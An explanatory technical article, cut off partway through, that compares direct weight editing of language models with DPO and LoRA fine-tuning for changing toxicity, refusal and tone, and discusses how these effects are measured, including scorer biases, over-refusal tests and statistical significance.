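# Editing a language model's weights to change toxicity, refusal and tone, compared with DPO and LoRA fine-tuning

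## What do weight editing, DPO and LoRA each change?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its output depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they repeatedly run text through the model, measure the error and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. A model that has learned to write fluently may still insult people, comply with dangerous requests or answer in an unsuitable tone, and the usual remedy is more training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model further on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for further training by learning a small addition to the weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. In a direct weight edit, an engineer uses a formula to calculate which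 weights to change and by how much, then changes them in one step without training the model further.

### One request, four answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's email account. It might answer in any of these ways:

| Answer | Toxic wording | Refuses | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No. Only a pathetic creep would want that." | yes | yes | hostile |
| "I can't help with access to another person's account." | no | yes | neutral |
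| "I won't help with the account, but a quarrel next door is miserable. Would mediation help?" | no | yes | warm |
| "Happy to help!", followed by working instructions | no | no | warm |

Toxicity here means insulting or hateful language, refusal means declining the request, and tone covers qualities such as warmth or gloom. The cheerful set of instructions is the most harmful of the four answers, but it contains no rude words, so a change that removed only toxic language would not affect it. A change that made the model refuse more often could produce the hostile refusal as easily as the warm one.

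Measurements also show that toxicity and tone can change separately. In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) edited LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion weights, to make it less toxic. Its toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, fell from 51.4 to 5.17, while the share of negative answers on another test hardly changed, from 63.7% to 65.3%. They then edited the same model to be more negative, which raised the share of negative answers to 74.2%, while toxicity stayed low, at 5.42.

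Whichever property an edit targets, it can also harm the model's general ability. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use a request for a short restaurant review to distinguish a model's leaning towards praise or complaint from its ability to write a review at all. A model pushed too hard towards praise may return a jumble of cheerful words. Any comparison of methods therefore has to measure changes in general ability as well as in the targeted property.

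### The parts of a transformer that edits alter

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model carries a vector, or list of numbers, from layer to layer; in LLaMA2-7B the list has 4,096 entries. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's initial vector, and each layer computes an output from it and adds that output to it. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), which concerns weight changes for safety, notes that a signal added by one component is therefore available to every later layer. This is why changing a few matrices in the middle of a model can change the text it produces.

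Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention consists of several heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head outputs a short vector, which an attention output matrix converts to the width of the residual stream before the model adds it to the stream.

The MLP works on one token at a time. In LLaMA-type models it computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big),$$

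where $x$ is the incoming vector, $\sigma$ is a function that lets large positive values through and mostly suppresses negative ones, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each row of the gate matrix acts as a detector. The model takes the dot product of that row with $x$, and the answer, after $\sigma$, helps to set how much of one matching column of the down matrix enters the residual stream. LLaMA2-7B has 11,008 such rows in each of its 32 layers. An edit to the gate matrix changes when a contribution enters the stream; an edit to the down matrix or to an attention output matrix changes the contribution itself.

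### How a property can be a direction

A model's activations, the vectors it computes while it runs, are points in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector $v$, and the dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far an activation $h$ lies along it. Much work on controlling models relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which Xu and colleagues describe as the idea that abstract concepts correspond approximately to linear subspaces of the activation space. Under this hypothesis, toxic and non-toxic text produce activations that differ systematically along some $v$. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes that a direction measured at one layer can be meaningful at others because all layers share one residual stream.

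The simplest way to find such a direction is to average the activations over toxic texts, average them over harmless texts, and subtract. A behaviour probe is a little more elaborate. Wang and colleagues ran labelled texts through the model, averaged the activations over all the tokens of each text, and trained a linear classifier on these averages:

$$P(y \mid \bar{x}) = \text{softmax}(W\bar{x}),$$

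where $\bar{x}$ is the averaged activation, $y$ is the label and $W$ has two rows, one for each class. Training turns each row into a vector that gives a high dot product with texts of its own class, so a row serves as a direction for the property. On texts held back from training, the probes classified 89.75% of cases correctly for toxic comments, 96.00% for answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) and 83.10% for negative emotion. The jailbreak figure comes from a collection of only 500 answers.

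High accuracy shows that a classifier can recover the property from the activations, but not whether the model relies on the same direction when it writes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about what to conclude from the presence of information in a network in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on model internals. Wang and colleagues ran a causal check by keeping the toxicity probe fixed and training the model's own weights to push activations away from the probe's toxic direction. Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 51.4 to 19.3, which suggests that the direction does affect the output. On ToxiGen, a test built around hateful statements about minority groups, it fell only from 79.1 to 74.8, so the direction captured much less of the toxicity which that test measures.

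### The DPO loss

Before DPO, developers who wanted a model to follow human preferences usually trained a second model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise the score without letting the language model drift too far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same goal leads to a loss, a number for training to minimise, that needs no separate scoring model:

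$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big), \qquad g_w = \log\frac{p(w)}{p_0(w)}, \qquad g_l = \log\frac{p(l)}{p_0(l)}$$

Here $w$ is the preferred answer to a prompt and $l$ is the rejected one. The model being trained gives an answer probability $p$, and a frozen reference copy, usually the model before DPO, gives it probability $p_0$. The log-ratios $g_w$ and $g_l$ measure how much more or less likely each answer has become. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training averages the loss over all pairs.

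In a hypothetical example, $\beta$ is 0.1, the default in the original experiments. The preferred answer in a pair has a log-ratio of +2, so the model gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference copy does. The rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3, so its probability is about a twentieth of what the reference copy gives it. The margin inside the brackets is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The logistic function turns 0.5 into about 0.62, so the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. The loss has fallen from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero.

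The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.47, although both answers would then be less likely than before. A low loss therefore does not guarantee that the preferred answer has become more likely.

Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model on summaries with a cruder loss that lacked this weighting, it fell into repeating a single word. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that including the reference copy in the formula limits how far the model drifts, which reinforcement learning needed a separate penalty to do. A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to the reference. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a gap of 1 between the log-ratios brings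 the loss down to 0.47, whereas the pair above needed a gap of 5.

In DPO, the preference pairs determine whether training changes toxicity, refusal or tone, because the formula has no term for any of them. Pairs in which a civil reply is chosen over an abusive one train the model to avoid toxicity, and pairs in which a refusal is chosen over a compliant answer to a dangerous request train it to refuse.

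### The LoRA update

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights, and ordinary fine-tuning may change every one of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original matrix $W_0$ and trained only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ is small. Together, $B$ and $A$ have $r(d + k)$ trainable values. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical width and 8 as a typical rank. For a square matrix of that width, $B$ and $A$ have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable values, one for every 256 weights in the full matrix.

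$B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. In practice, the product $BA$ is also multiplied by a constant. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and store the sum, so the model runs no slower than the original. In tests on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288.

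### An objective, a restriction and a computation

A direct edit is a way of computing a change to the weights. DPO is a training objective, which defines what counts as an improvement but doesn't specify which weights may change. LoRA restricts the possible weight changes, and Hu and colleagues describe it as "agnostic to training objective". A developer can therefore combine the two, using the DPO loss to set the direction of each training step and applying that step to LoRA's low-rank matrices $B$ and $A$.

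Direct edits and LoRA overlap as well. A rank-one edit adds the outer product of two vectors, $uv^\top$, to a weight matrix. A LoRA update of rank 1 has a $B$ with a single column and an $A$ with a single row, and their product is also an outer product of two vectors. The finished changes have the same form, and what differs is whether training or a formula chose the vectors. The edit by Wang and colleagues is an instance, though at first sight it looks much larger. They pick the gate rows that point most nearly opposite to the probe and add the same multiple of the probe's vector to each:

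$$v_{\text{select}} \leftarrow v_{\text{select}} + \alpha W,$$

where $W$ now stands for the probe's vector and $\alpha$ is the edit strength. The edit alters 16,384 rows, or 67 million individual weights. Yet within any one gate matrix every altered row receives the same addition, so the change to that matrix is an outer product, of rank one.

Papers that set an edit against "DPO" and "LoRA" are therefore comparing packages of choices:

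| Label in a comparison | Objective | Allowed changes | How the change is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | usually to reproduce example answers | low-rank additions | gradient training |
| DPO | to favour preferred over rejected answers | all weights, or low-rank additions if run through LoRA | gradient training |
| Edit by Wang and colleagues | to shift activations away from a behaviour | one vector added to chosen gate rows | a formula, once a probe exists |

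Xu and colleagues varied the training objective and the restriction on the update independently. They trained a full down matrix in one layer, a LoRA update and a single added vector, each with supervised fine-tuning (training to reproduce example answers) and again with RePS, an objective that, like DPO, learns from preferences. They scored the results from 0 to 2, combining how strongly a target concept appears with fluency and how well the model follows the instruction. On Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, the objective had the greater effect on the two matrix updates. Preference training raised LoRA from 1.52 to 1.65 and the full matrix from 1.45 to 1.64, while switching between LoRA and the full matrix under the same objective changed the score by less than 0.07. On Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the restriction mattered more. Under supervised fine-tuning, the full matrix scored 1.13, LoRA 1.32 and the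 single vector 1.58. If a comparison changes the objective and the restriction together, readers can't tell which of them produced the difference.

The label "LoRA" is the most confusing, because in this literature it usually means supervised fine-tuning done with LoRA. In the detoxification test by Wang and colleagues, the LoRA baseline made the model worse on ToxiGen, raising its score from 79.1 to 86.7. They attribute this to the training examples, which were online comments labelled non-toxic. Some were plainly abusive, and the model learned to imitate them. The result shows the risk of training on noisy example answers, but it is little evidence about low-rank updates.

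Direct edits can also involve training. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "training-free" only for methods that compute no gradients for the model or any auxiliary component. An edit built on a trained probe doesn't qualify, although fitting a classifier with two rows takes far less computation than fine-tuning the model. The survey also suggests there is little evidence on weight editing. Of the 27 training-free methods it covers, 22 aim to reduce unsafe output or jailbreaks and only one edits weights; the rest alter prompts, activations or the choice of output words. Most of the papers tested a method only on the property it was designed to improve.

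### Two neighbouring techniques

Researchers also edit weights to correct single facts, such as the name of an office-holder. Such an edit should change only the answers to a few related questions, whereas a behaviour edit has to affect replies on any subject, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. Xu and colleagues point out that adding a fixed vector $v$ after a layer computes $Wh + b$ is the same as adding $v$ to the constant term $b$. Steering therefore shifts the layer's output by the same amount for every input. A change $\Delta W$ to the weight matrix instead adds $\Delta W h$, which depends on the activation $h$, so an edit can in principle have a large effect on an abusive prompt and almost none on an arithmetic problem.

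## How are toxicity, refusal, tone and general ability measured?

Researchers measure an edit's effects by giving the original and edited models the same prompts and scoring their answers. Software does nearly all the scoring because one comparison can produce thousands of answers. Each scoring method is prone to particular errors, some of which can make an edit look better than it is.

### Toxicity

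RealToxicityPrompts contains about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, and a classifier scores the model's continuations. Wang and colleagues used the challenge subset, roughly 1,200 openings that reliably drew toxic text from earlier language models. LLaMA2-7B's score of 51.4 before editing therefore describes its behaviour on prompts likely to produce toxic text, not in ordinary conversation.

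Much of the hostile language in ToxiGen contains no slurs or swear words. In the examples that Wang and colleagues print, each prompt lists several hateful sentences about one group and the model writes the next one, so it can fail just by continuing the pattern.

Researchers usually measure toxicity with Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a text a score between 0 and 1. Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative, and researchers can run it on their own machines. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. They point out that its score doesn't correspond to the severity of a comment or to the share of readers who would object to it. Researchers often label a text as toxic or not by choosing a threshold for the score, and this choice can greatly affect the results. For example,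 if an edit lowers the score of every answer from 0.55 to 0.45, the share of answers labelled toxic at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 100% to zero, while the average score falls by only 0.10.

Results reported under the same benchmark name may also use different units. Wang and colleagues report a percentage for RealToxicityPrompts. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, Xu and Sheng (2026) rewrote the benchmark's openings as chat prompts and reported Perspective scores between 0 and 1, so readers can't compare the two results directly.

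Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026. Jigsaw has also retrained the model without publishing version numbers. In a test cited by Hartmann and colleagues, researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Scores can still be compared within one study if the researchers scored all the models at about the same time, but not between studies from different years. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but the archive doesn't cover text from newly edited models. For new work they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with published weights.

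The scorers have known biases too. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often and misses hateful text that takes background knowledge to recognize. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's comment datasets, and according to its documentation, it rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. An edit could therefore improve a model's score by making it avoid swear words or mentions of gay people, without making it less hostile.

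Toxicity scores can also be less reliable when the edit and the scorer are based on data from the same source. Wang and colleagues trained their toxicity probe on Jigsaw comments. If Perspective or Detoxify scores a model edited with such a probe, the edit and the scorer may share mistakes that the score won't reveal. A sample of answers labelled by people would be a more independent check.

### Refusal

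The easiest way to measure refusal is to search each answer for stock phrases such as "I can't help". Si and colleagues did this with a prepared list of phrases. The method would miss refusals that contain no stock phrase, such as the hostile answer about the neighbour's email account, "No. Only a pathetic creep would want that". An answer that began with an apology and then gave the instructions would wrongly count as a refusal. Phrase matching is especially risky after a tone edit, which may change how a model words its refusals without changing how often it refuses.

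Researchers can instead prompt a language model, called a judge model, to grade another model's answers. Wang and colleagues used both phrase matching and GPT-4. A judge model can recognise an unusual refusal, but its grades depend on its instructions. In their safety prompt, Xu and Sheng give GPT-4 the answer without the original request and tell it to mark a harmful answer "unsafe" and anything else "safe".

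This wording matters when an edit has damaged the model. Xu and Sheng's prompt classes nonsense as safe, while phrase matching counts it as compliance. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in its test of instructions to write sexist replies. Its judge sorted answers into sexist, fair, refused and broken, so a model could not improve its result by producing nonsense.

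Even an accurate refusal rate means little by itself, since a model that declined every request would score 100%. Over-refusal tests therefore measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, along with unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench uses the same approach with many more prompts. For example, an edit might raise refusal of harmful requests from 65% to 77%. If refusal of harmless requests stays at 5%, the model has become better at telling the two apart, but if it rises from 5% to 17%, the model has mostly become more reluctant to answer anything.

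Few studies report both a refusal rate and an over-refusal rate. Si and colleagues surveyed 27 papers and found that only five tested over-refusal, and the one weight-editing paper in the survey did not. Wang and colleagues report only a refusal rate for their edit, so their result can't show whether the edited model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Tone

Tone has no standard classifier comparable to Perspective, and researchers usually use another language model to judge it. Wang and colleagues gave LLaMA2-7B negative messages and asked ChatGPT to rate its replies. They looked for a shift from negative to neutral or positive, so an edit meant to make the model more positive could count as successful even if the replies were only neutral.

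Xu and Sheng used GPT-4 to rate style adherence and quality. For style adherence, GPT-4 answers yes or no, with instructions to answer no only if the reply "clearly lacks the intended style", so doubtful cases count as successes. For quality, GPT-4 compares the reply with a reference answer it wrote itself and gives a score from 1 to 10. Style adherence is also one of the criteria for this score, so the two ratings overlap. A GPT-4-based evaluator also helped choose which direction to put into the model. The edit may therefore have been partly fitted to GPT-4's idea of a poetic or gloomy reply, although the DPO baseline also learned from answers written by GPT-4.

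Whether to trust such a judge depends on how well it agrees with people. Raw agreement can mislead, because two raters who call nearly everything positive will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two raters agree on 85% of replies and each calls half of them positive, chance agreement is 50% and $\kappa$ is 0.70. If each calls 90% of the replies positive, chance agreement is 82%, and the same 85% gives a $\kappa$ of only 0.17.

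Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured a $\kappa$ of 0.71 between their judge and human raters on sexism, and 0.67 between the raters themselves. The judge therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, though the human sample was small. This is encouraging for judge models in general, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT's or GPT-4's ratings of warmth or gloom match people's. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Xu and Sheng describe checking their tone ratings against human raters. A small study with two or three raters per reply would do much to settle the question.

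### General ability

Wang and colleagues used five tests of general ability, which recur in much of the literature:

| Test | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | answers four-option questions on 57 academic and professional subjects | accuracy; guessing gives about 25% |
| GSM8K | solves school arithmetic problems written in words | share of exact final answers |
| BBH | works through difficult reasoning tasks from a larger collection, BIG-Bench | share of exact answers |
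| TyDi QA | answers questions in typologically varied languages | F1, the overlap with a correct answer |
| WikiText | predicts the next token in Wikipedia articles | perplexity; lower is better |

For a text of $N$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity of 6.10 on WikiText means that it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Perplexity is cheap to compute and rises when an edit damages fluency, but it can miss a loss of knowledge or reasoning. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues accepted only edits that kept perplexity below 1.15 times its original value. The edits they selected against sexism met that limit and still lowered MMLU accuracy by between 0.5 and 5.4 points.

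Papers often average several accuracy scores, which can hide a large loss on one test. When Wang and colleagues edited LLaMA2-7B to be more negative, the average of its four accuracy scores fell from 35.9 to 32.4. BBH fell by only one point, but GSM8K fell from 14.6 to 10.3, a loss of nearly a third of the model's correct arithmetic answers. If the edit had reduced GSM8K to zero and left the other three scores unchanged, the average would have fallen by 3.65 points, close to the actual drop of 3.5.

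The meaning of "general ability" also varies between papers. In the survey by Si and colleagues, ten of the 27 papers used MMLU, four used GSM8K and three used WikiText. A method can therefore appear harmless because nobody tested the ability it damaged.

### How much of a difference is noise?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is

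$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 65% accuracy on 2,000 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35 / 2000}$, or about 1.1 percentage points. At 14.6% on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, it is about 1.0 point. The difference between two scores has a larger standard error because both scores contribute error. If the scores came from separate samples, it would be about 1.5 points in the first case and 1.4 in the second, and a loss would have to reach roughly 3 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

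By this standard, the fall from 14.6 to 10.3 on GSM8K is real. When Wang and colleagues made the same model more positive, its score fell to 12.6, which could be chance. Their detoxified model scored 14.4, about three fewer correct answers than the original model. Many reported losses of a point or less are similarly uninformative, as are many claims that an edit caused no loss.

Researchers can do better at no extra cost, because both models answer the same questions. A paired test looks only at the questions on which the models differ. Let $b$ be the number that only the original model gets right and $c$ the number that only the edited model gets right. The loss is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is approximately

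$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

Suppose editing a model lowers its accuracy on 2,000 questions from 65% to 63.5%, a net loss of 30 correct answers. If the edited model lost 50 correct answers and gained 20, the standard error of the change is 0.4 points and the loss is clearly real. If it lost 430 and gained 400, the standard error is 1.4 points and the loss could easily be chance. The accuracy figures are the same in both cases, so readers need the numbers of answers lost and gained, or an interval computed from them.

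Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to compute a confidence interval for the difference between methods. They resampled the test items with replacement 2,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. In their tests where models were told to lie, the edit beat the best alternative by several points on average, but the lead was statistically significant on only three of five models.

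Behaviour tests often have fewer items than ability tests, so their standard errors are larger. The sexism test had 116 items, which gives a standard error of up to 4.6 points for each model. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, a rise in over-refusal from 10% to 14% could also be due to chance, unless a paired test showed otherwise.

### What a fair comparison with DPO or LoRA needs

The methods should learn from the same data. If one gets cleaner examples, the result may reflect the examples rather than the method. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) say in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* that their edit needs orders of magnitude less data than DPO and copes better with wrong labels. Their edit uses matched toxic and non-toxic sentences, and DPO can train on the same pairs. Giving both methods identical pairs, in several quantities and with several rates of labelling error,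 would test both claims.

The baselines also need as much tuning as the edit. Xu and Sheng's edit had a quality score of 5.23 when its strength was fixed at 1.0 and 7.13 when they tuned the strength for each style. Such a gap could decide a comparison if the researchers tuned only their own method. The settings to tune include $\beta$, the learning rate and the length of training for DPO, and also the rank for LoRA. Researchers should choose all of these on validation data and keep the test data for the final scores. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues split their data this way, though they searched more settings for some methods than for others and did not compare their edit with fine-tuning.

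Comparing methods at one setting each is still not enough, because a stronger edit usually changes behaviour more and does more damage. Researchers therefore run each method at several strengths and plot a trade-off curve of the change in behaviour against the loss of general ability, for example the refusal rate against accuracy on GSM8K. They discard any setting that another setting of the same method beats on both measures. One method is better throughout if its curve lies above the other's at every level of damage. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared their edit with activation steering on Qwen2.5-32B, the curves crossed on one of the two lying tests, so the better method depended on how much damage a user would accept. DPO and LoRA also have trade-off curves, because more training usually changes a model further. Wang and colleagues plotted LoRA's scores after successive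 rounds of training, but their main comparison uses one point per method.

Repeated runs capture noise that the standard error leaves out. DPO and LoRA training involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, so a second run gives a different model. A formula gives the same edit every time from the same examples, but other examples could have produced a different edit. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues averaged their lying results over three random seeds for generating answers, which covers variation in the generated text but not in how the edit was made.

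Finally, researchers should score every property after every change, including the ones they did not mean to alter. When Xu and Sheng edited LLaMA2-7B-Chat to change its style, its average Perspective toxicity score rose from 0.10 to 0.20. They attribute the rise mainly to pessimistic and similarly blunt styles, and the score fell markedly when they left those styles out. Human readers would have to decide whether the edited model had become more insulting or whether Perspective gives gloomy text high scores even when it isn't insulting.

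## Can one editing recipe change toxicity, refusal and tone?

In most papers on weight editing, researchers change only one property. Wang and colleagues applied the same method, Model Surgery, to toxicity, refusal and tone, changing only the labelled examples it used. It shifted all three properties in the intended direction while largely preserving general ability. However, they compared it with DPO only on toxicity, and they tested refusal on a different model from the other two properties.

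### Building the edit

The recipe starts with labelled texts. Toxicity uses online comments from Jigsaw's collection, refusal uses 500 answers to jailbreak prompts, and tone uses the comments in GoEmotions, a dataset labelled by emotion. The model reads up to 100 tokens of each text, and a behaviour probe learns to separate the two classes from the averaged activations of one layer. The main detoxification edit uses the last layer. Fitting the probe takes nine passes through the examples and does not change the model's weights.

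The next step computes the cosine similarity between the probe and each of the 352,256 rows in the gate matrices. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Wang and colleagues keep the 16,384 rows with the most negative values, an average of 512 per layer. A row that points against the toxic direction gives a negative value when the input is toxic. Its neuron (the gate row together with the matching column of the down matrix) therefore stays almost inactive on toxic text, and the edit is meant to activate it.

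Ideally, the comparison would use the average vector that each MLP receives while the model processes toxic text. That vector differs from layer to layer and from token to token, so Wang and colleagues use the one probe in place of all of them. They justify this by noting that the residual stream carries much the same vector through all the layers.

The last step multiplies the probe by the edit strength $\alpha$ and adds the result to each selected row. This changes 67 million weights, about 1% of the model. Reproducing the change requires only the probe (a vector of 4,096 numbers), $\alpha$ and a list of the selected rows.

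The published formula does not make clear whether the edit adds the toxic or the non-toxic row of the two-class probe, because it uses the same symbol for the whole probe and the added vector. The stated aim, to make silent neurons respond to toxic text, requires the toxic row. The measurements are consistent with this reading, because the selected neurons became more active on toxic prompts after the edit, whereas adding a vector that points away from toxic text would have made them less active. Adding the toxic row can still make the model less toxic because the gate matrix only controls when a neuron responds, while other weights determine what the neuron then writes.

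### One neuron on a toxic input

Let $v$ be a selected gate row, $w$ the toxic row of the probe and $x$ the vector that enters the MLP. After the edit, the neuron's gate value is

$$(v + \alpha w)\cdot x = v\cdot x + \alpha\,(w\cdot x).$$

LLaMA models then apply the function $\sigma(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. In a hypothetical example, $v \cdot x$ is −3 and $w \cdot x$ is 5 for some toxic input. The strength in the last row of the table is the one Wang and colleagues used for detoxification.

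| Edit strength $\alpha$ | Gate value | After $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unedited) | −3.0 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1.08 | 2.4 | 2.20 |

The model multiplies the result by the value from the up matrix. If that value is 0.5, the unedited neuron adds −0.07 times its down column to the residual stream, while the edited neuron adds 1.10 times the column. If an input has no component along the probe, $w \cdot x$ is zero and the edit does not change the neuron's output.

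The example also shows why an edit's effect need not grow in proportion to its strength. This neuron hardly changes until $\alpha$ passes 0.6, where its gate value becomes positive. Wang and colleagues print continuations that show a similar jump. In one, the prompt describes a feminist berating a man called Benjamin. The model continues with "sexist pig" both unedited and at a strength of 0.5, with only "sexist" at 0.7, and with "suffering male" at 1.0. They used a strength of 1.08 for toxicity and 1 for refusal and tone. They don't state in their list of settings which data they used to choose these values.

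The method's selection rule uses only the gate rows, not the down columns, so it doesn't guarantee that a newly active neuron will promote civil text. Wang and colleagues explain the edit with a simplified MLP that has no up matrix. In LLaMA's MLP, the up value can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its down column from the residual stream. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether activating thousands of these neurons moves the model away from toxic text.

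When Jigsaw comments were passed through the edited model, the original probe's loss rose from 0.259 to 0.365 for toxic comments and fell from 0.243 to 0.214 for non-toxic ones. The probe's typical confidence that a toxic comment was toxic fell from about 0.77 to 0.69. The activations moved modestly in the intended direction, much less than the model's writing changed, and the probe would still recognise most of the toxic comments.

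### Toxicity

Lower scores are better in the first two columns of this table, and the last column is the mean of GSM8K, BBH, MMLU and TyDi QA. All results are for LLaMA2-7B.

| Method | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | Mean ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 51.4 | 79.1 | 35.9 |
| LoRA (supervised fine-tuning) | 34.4 | 86.7 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 8.50 | 68.7 | 35.6 |
| Contrastive decoding | 14.6 | 73.5 | 35.6 |
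| Subtracting a toxic direction at run time | 15.9 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Model Surgery | 5.17 | 39.9 | 34.9 |

DPO is the strongest trained baseline. It removed 83% of the measured toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, while the edit removed 90%. The edit's score is 3.3 points better than DPO's. That difference is small in practice but probably real, since its standard error is roughly one point with about 1,200 prompts. On ToxiGen the edit leads by almost 29 points. DPO kept slightly more general ability, but the 0.7-point difference is too small to rank the two methods.

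The ToxiGen result may depend on the preference pairs used for DPO. A model trained on pairs built around swearing would learn little about how to continue a list of slur-free statements about a minority. Training on pairs that include such statements might close much of the gap. The table has only one DPO model, so it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the training data.

Subtracting a toxic direction from the last layer's activations, a form of activation steering, also lowered the ToxiGen score considerably, but BBH fell from 39.0 to 15.7 and TyDi QA from 48.1 to 21.3. Model Surgery lowered BBH and TyDi QA by 1.3 and 2.5 points. This is some evidence that the weight edit benefits from varying its effect with the input, which a fixed subtraction can't do. Contrastive decoding, which trains artificial input tokens and uses them to subtract toxic features during generation,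 preserved the model's abilities but barely changed the ToxiGen score.

Wang and colleagues repeated the detoxification on three other models:

| Model | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | Mean ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLLaMA-7B | 48.2 → 10.9 | 83.5 → 43.6 | 33.1 → 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 7.67 | 83.1 → 32.5 | 53.7 → 53.2 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 43.5 → 11.8 | 84.2 → 67.7 | 59.8 → 58.6 |

Mistral-7B comes from a different developer, and the recipe worked on it at least as well as on LLaMA2-7B. It worked less well on the largest model, whose ToxiGen score fell by only a fifth, compared with about half for the two LLaMA-type models with seven billion weights. The recipe may need a different strength or more rows at that size, or one direction may capture less of how a larger model represents prejudice. One large model is too little evidence to decide between these explanations. None of the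 three models has a DPO or LoRA result to compare with the edit.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. Wang and colleagues ran a series of them on the detoxification of LLaMA2-7B:

| Version of the edit | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | Mean ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full edit | 5.17 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Random vector added to the selected rows | 41.2 | 76.9 | 35.1 |
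| Probe added to random rows | 15.0 | 74.5 | 34.7 |
| Probe subtracted from the rows most aligned with it | 34.8 | 79.9 | 35.1 |
| Probe from layer 1 | 31.2 | 74.5 | 28.8 |
| Probe from layer 16 | 4.59 | 41.1 | 33.2 |
| First quarter of the layers left out | 6.18 | 41.5 | 34.6 |
| Second quarter left out | 23.1 | 76.4 | 36.2 |
| Third quarter left out | 18.9 | 66.6 | 34.4 |
| Last quarter left out | 9.26 | 50.7 | 35.3 |

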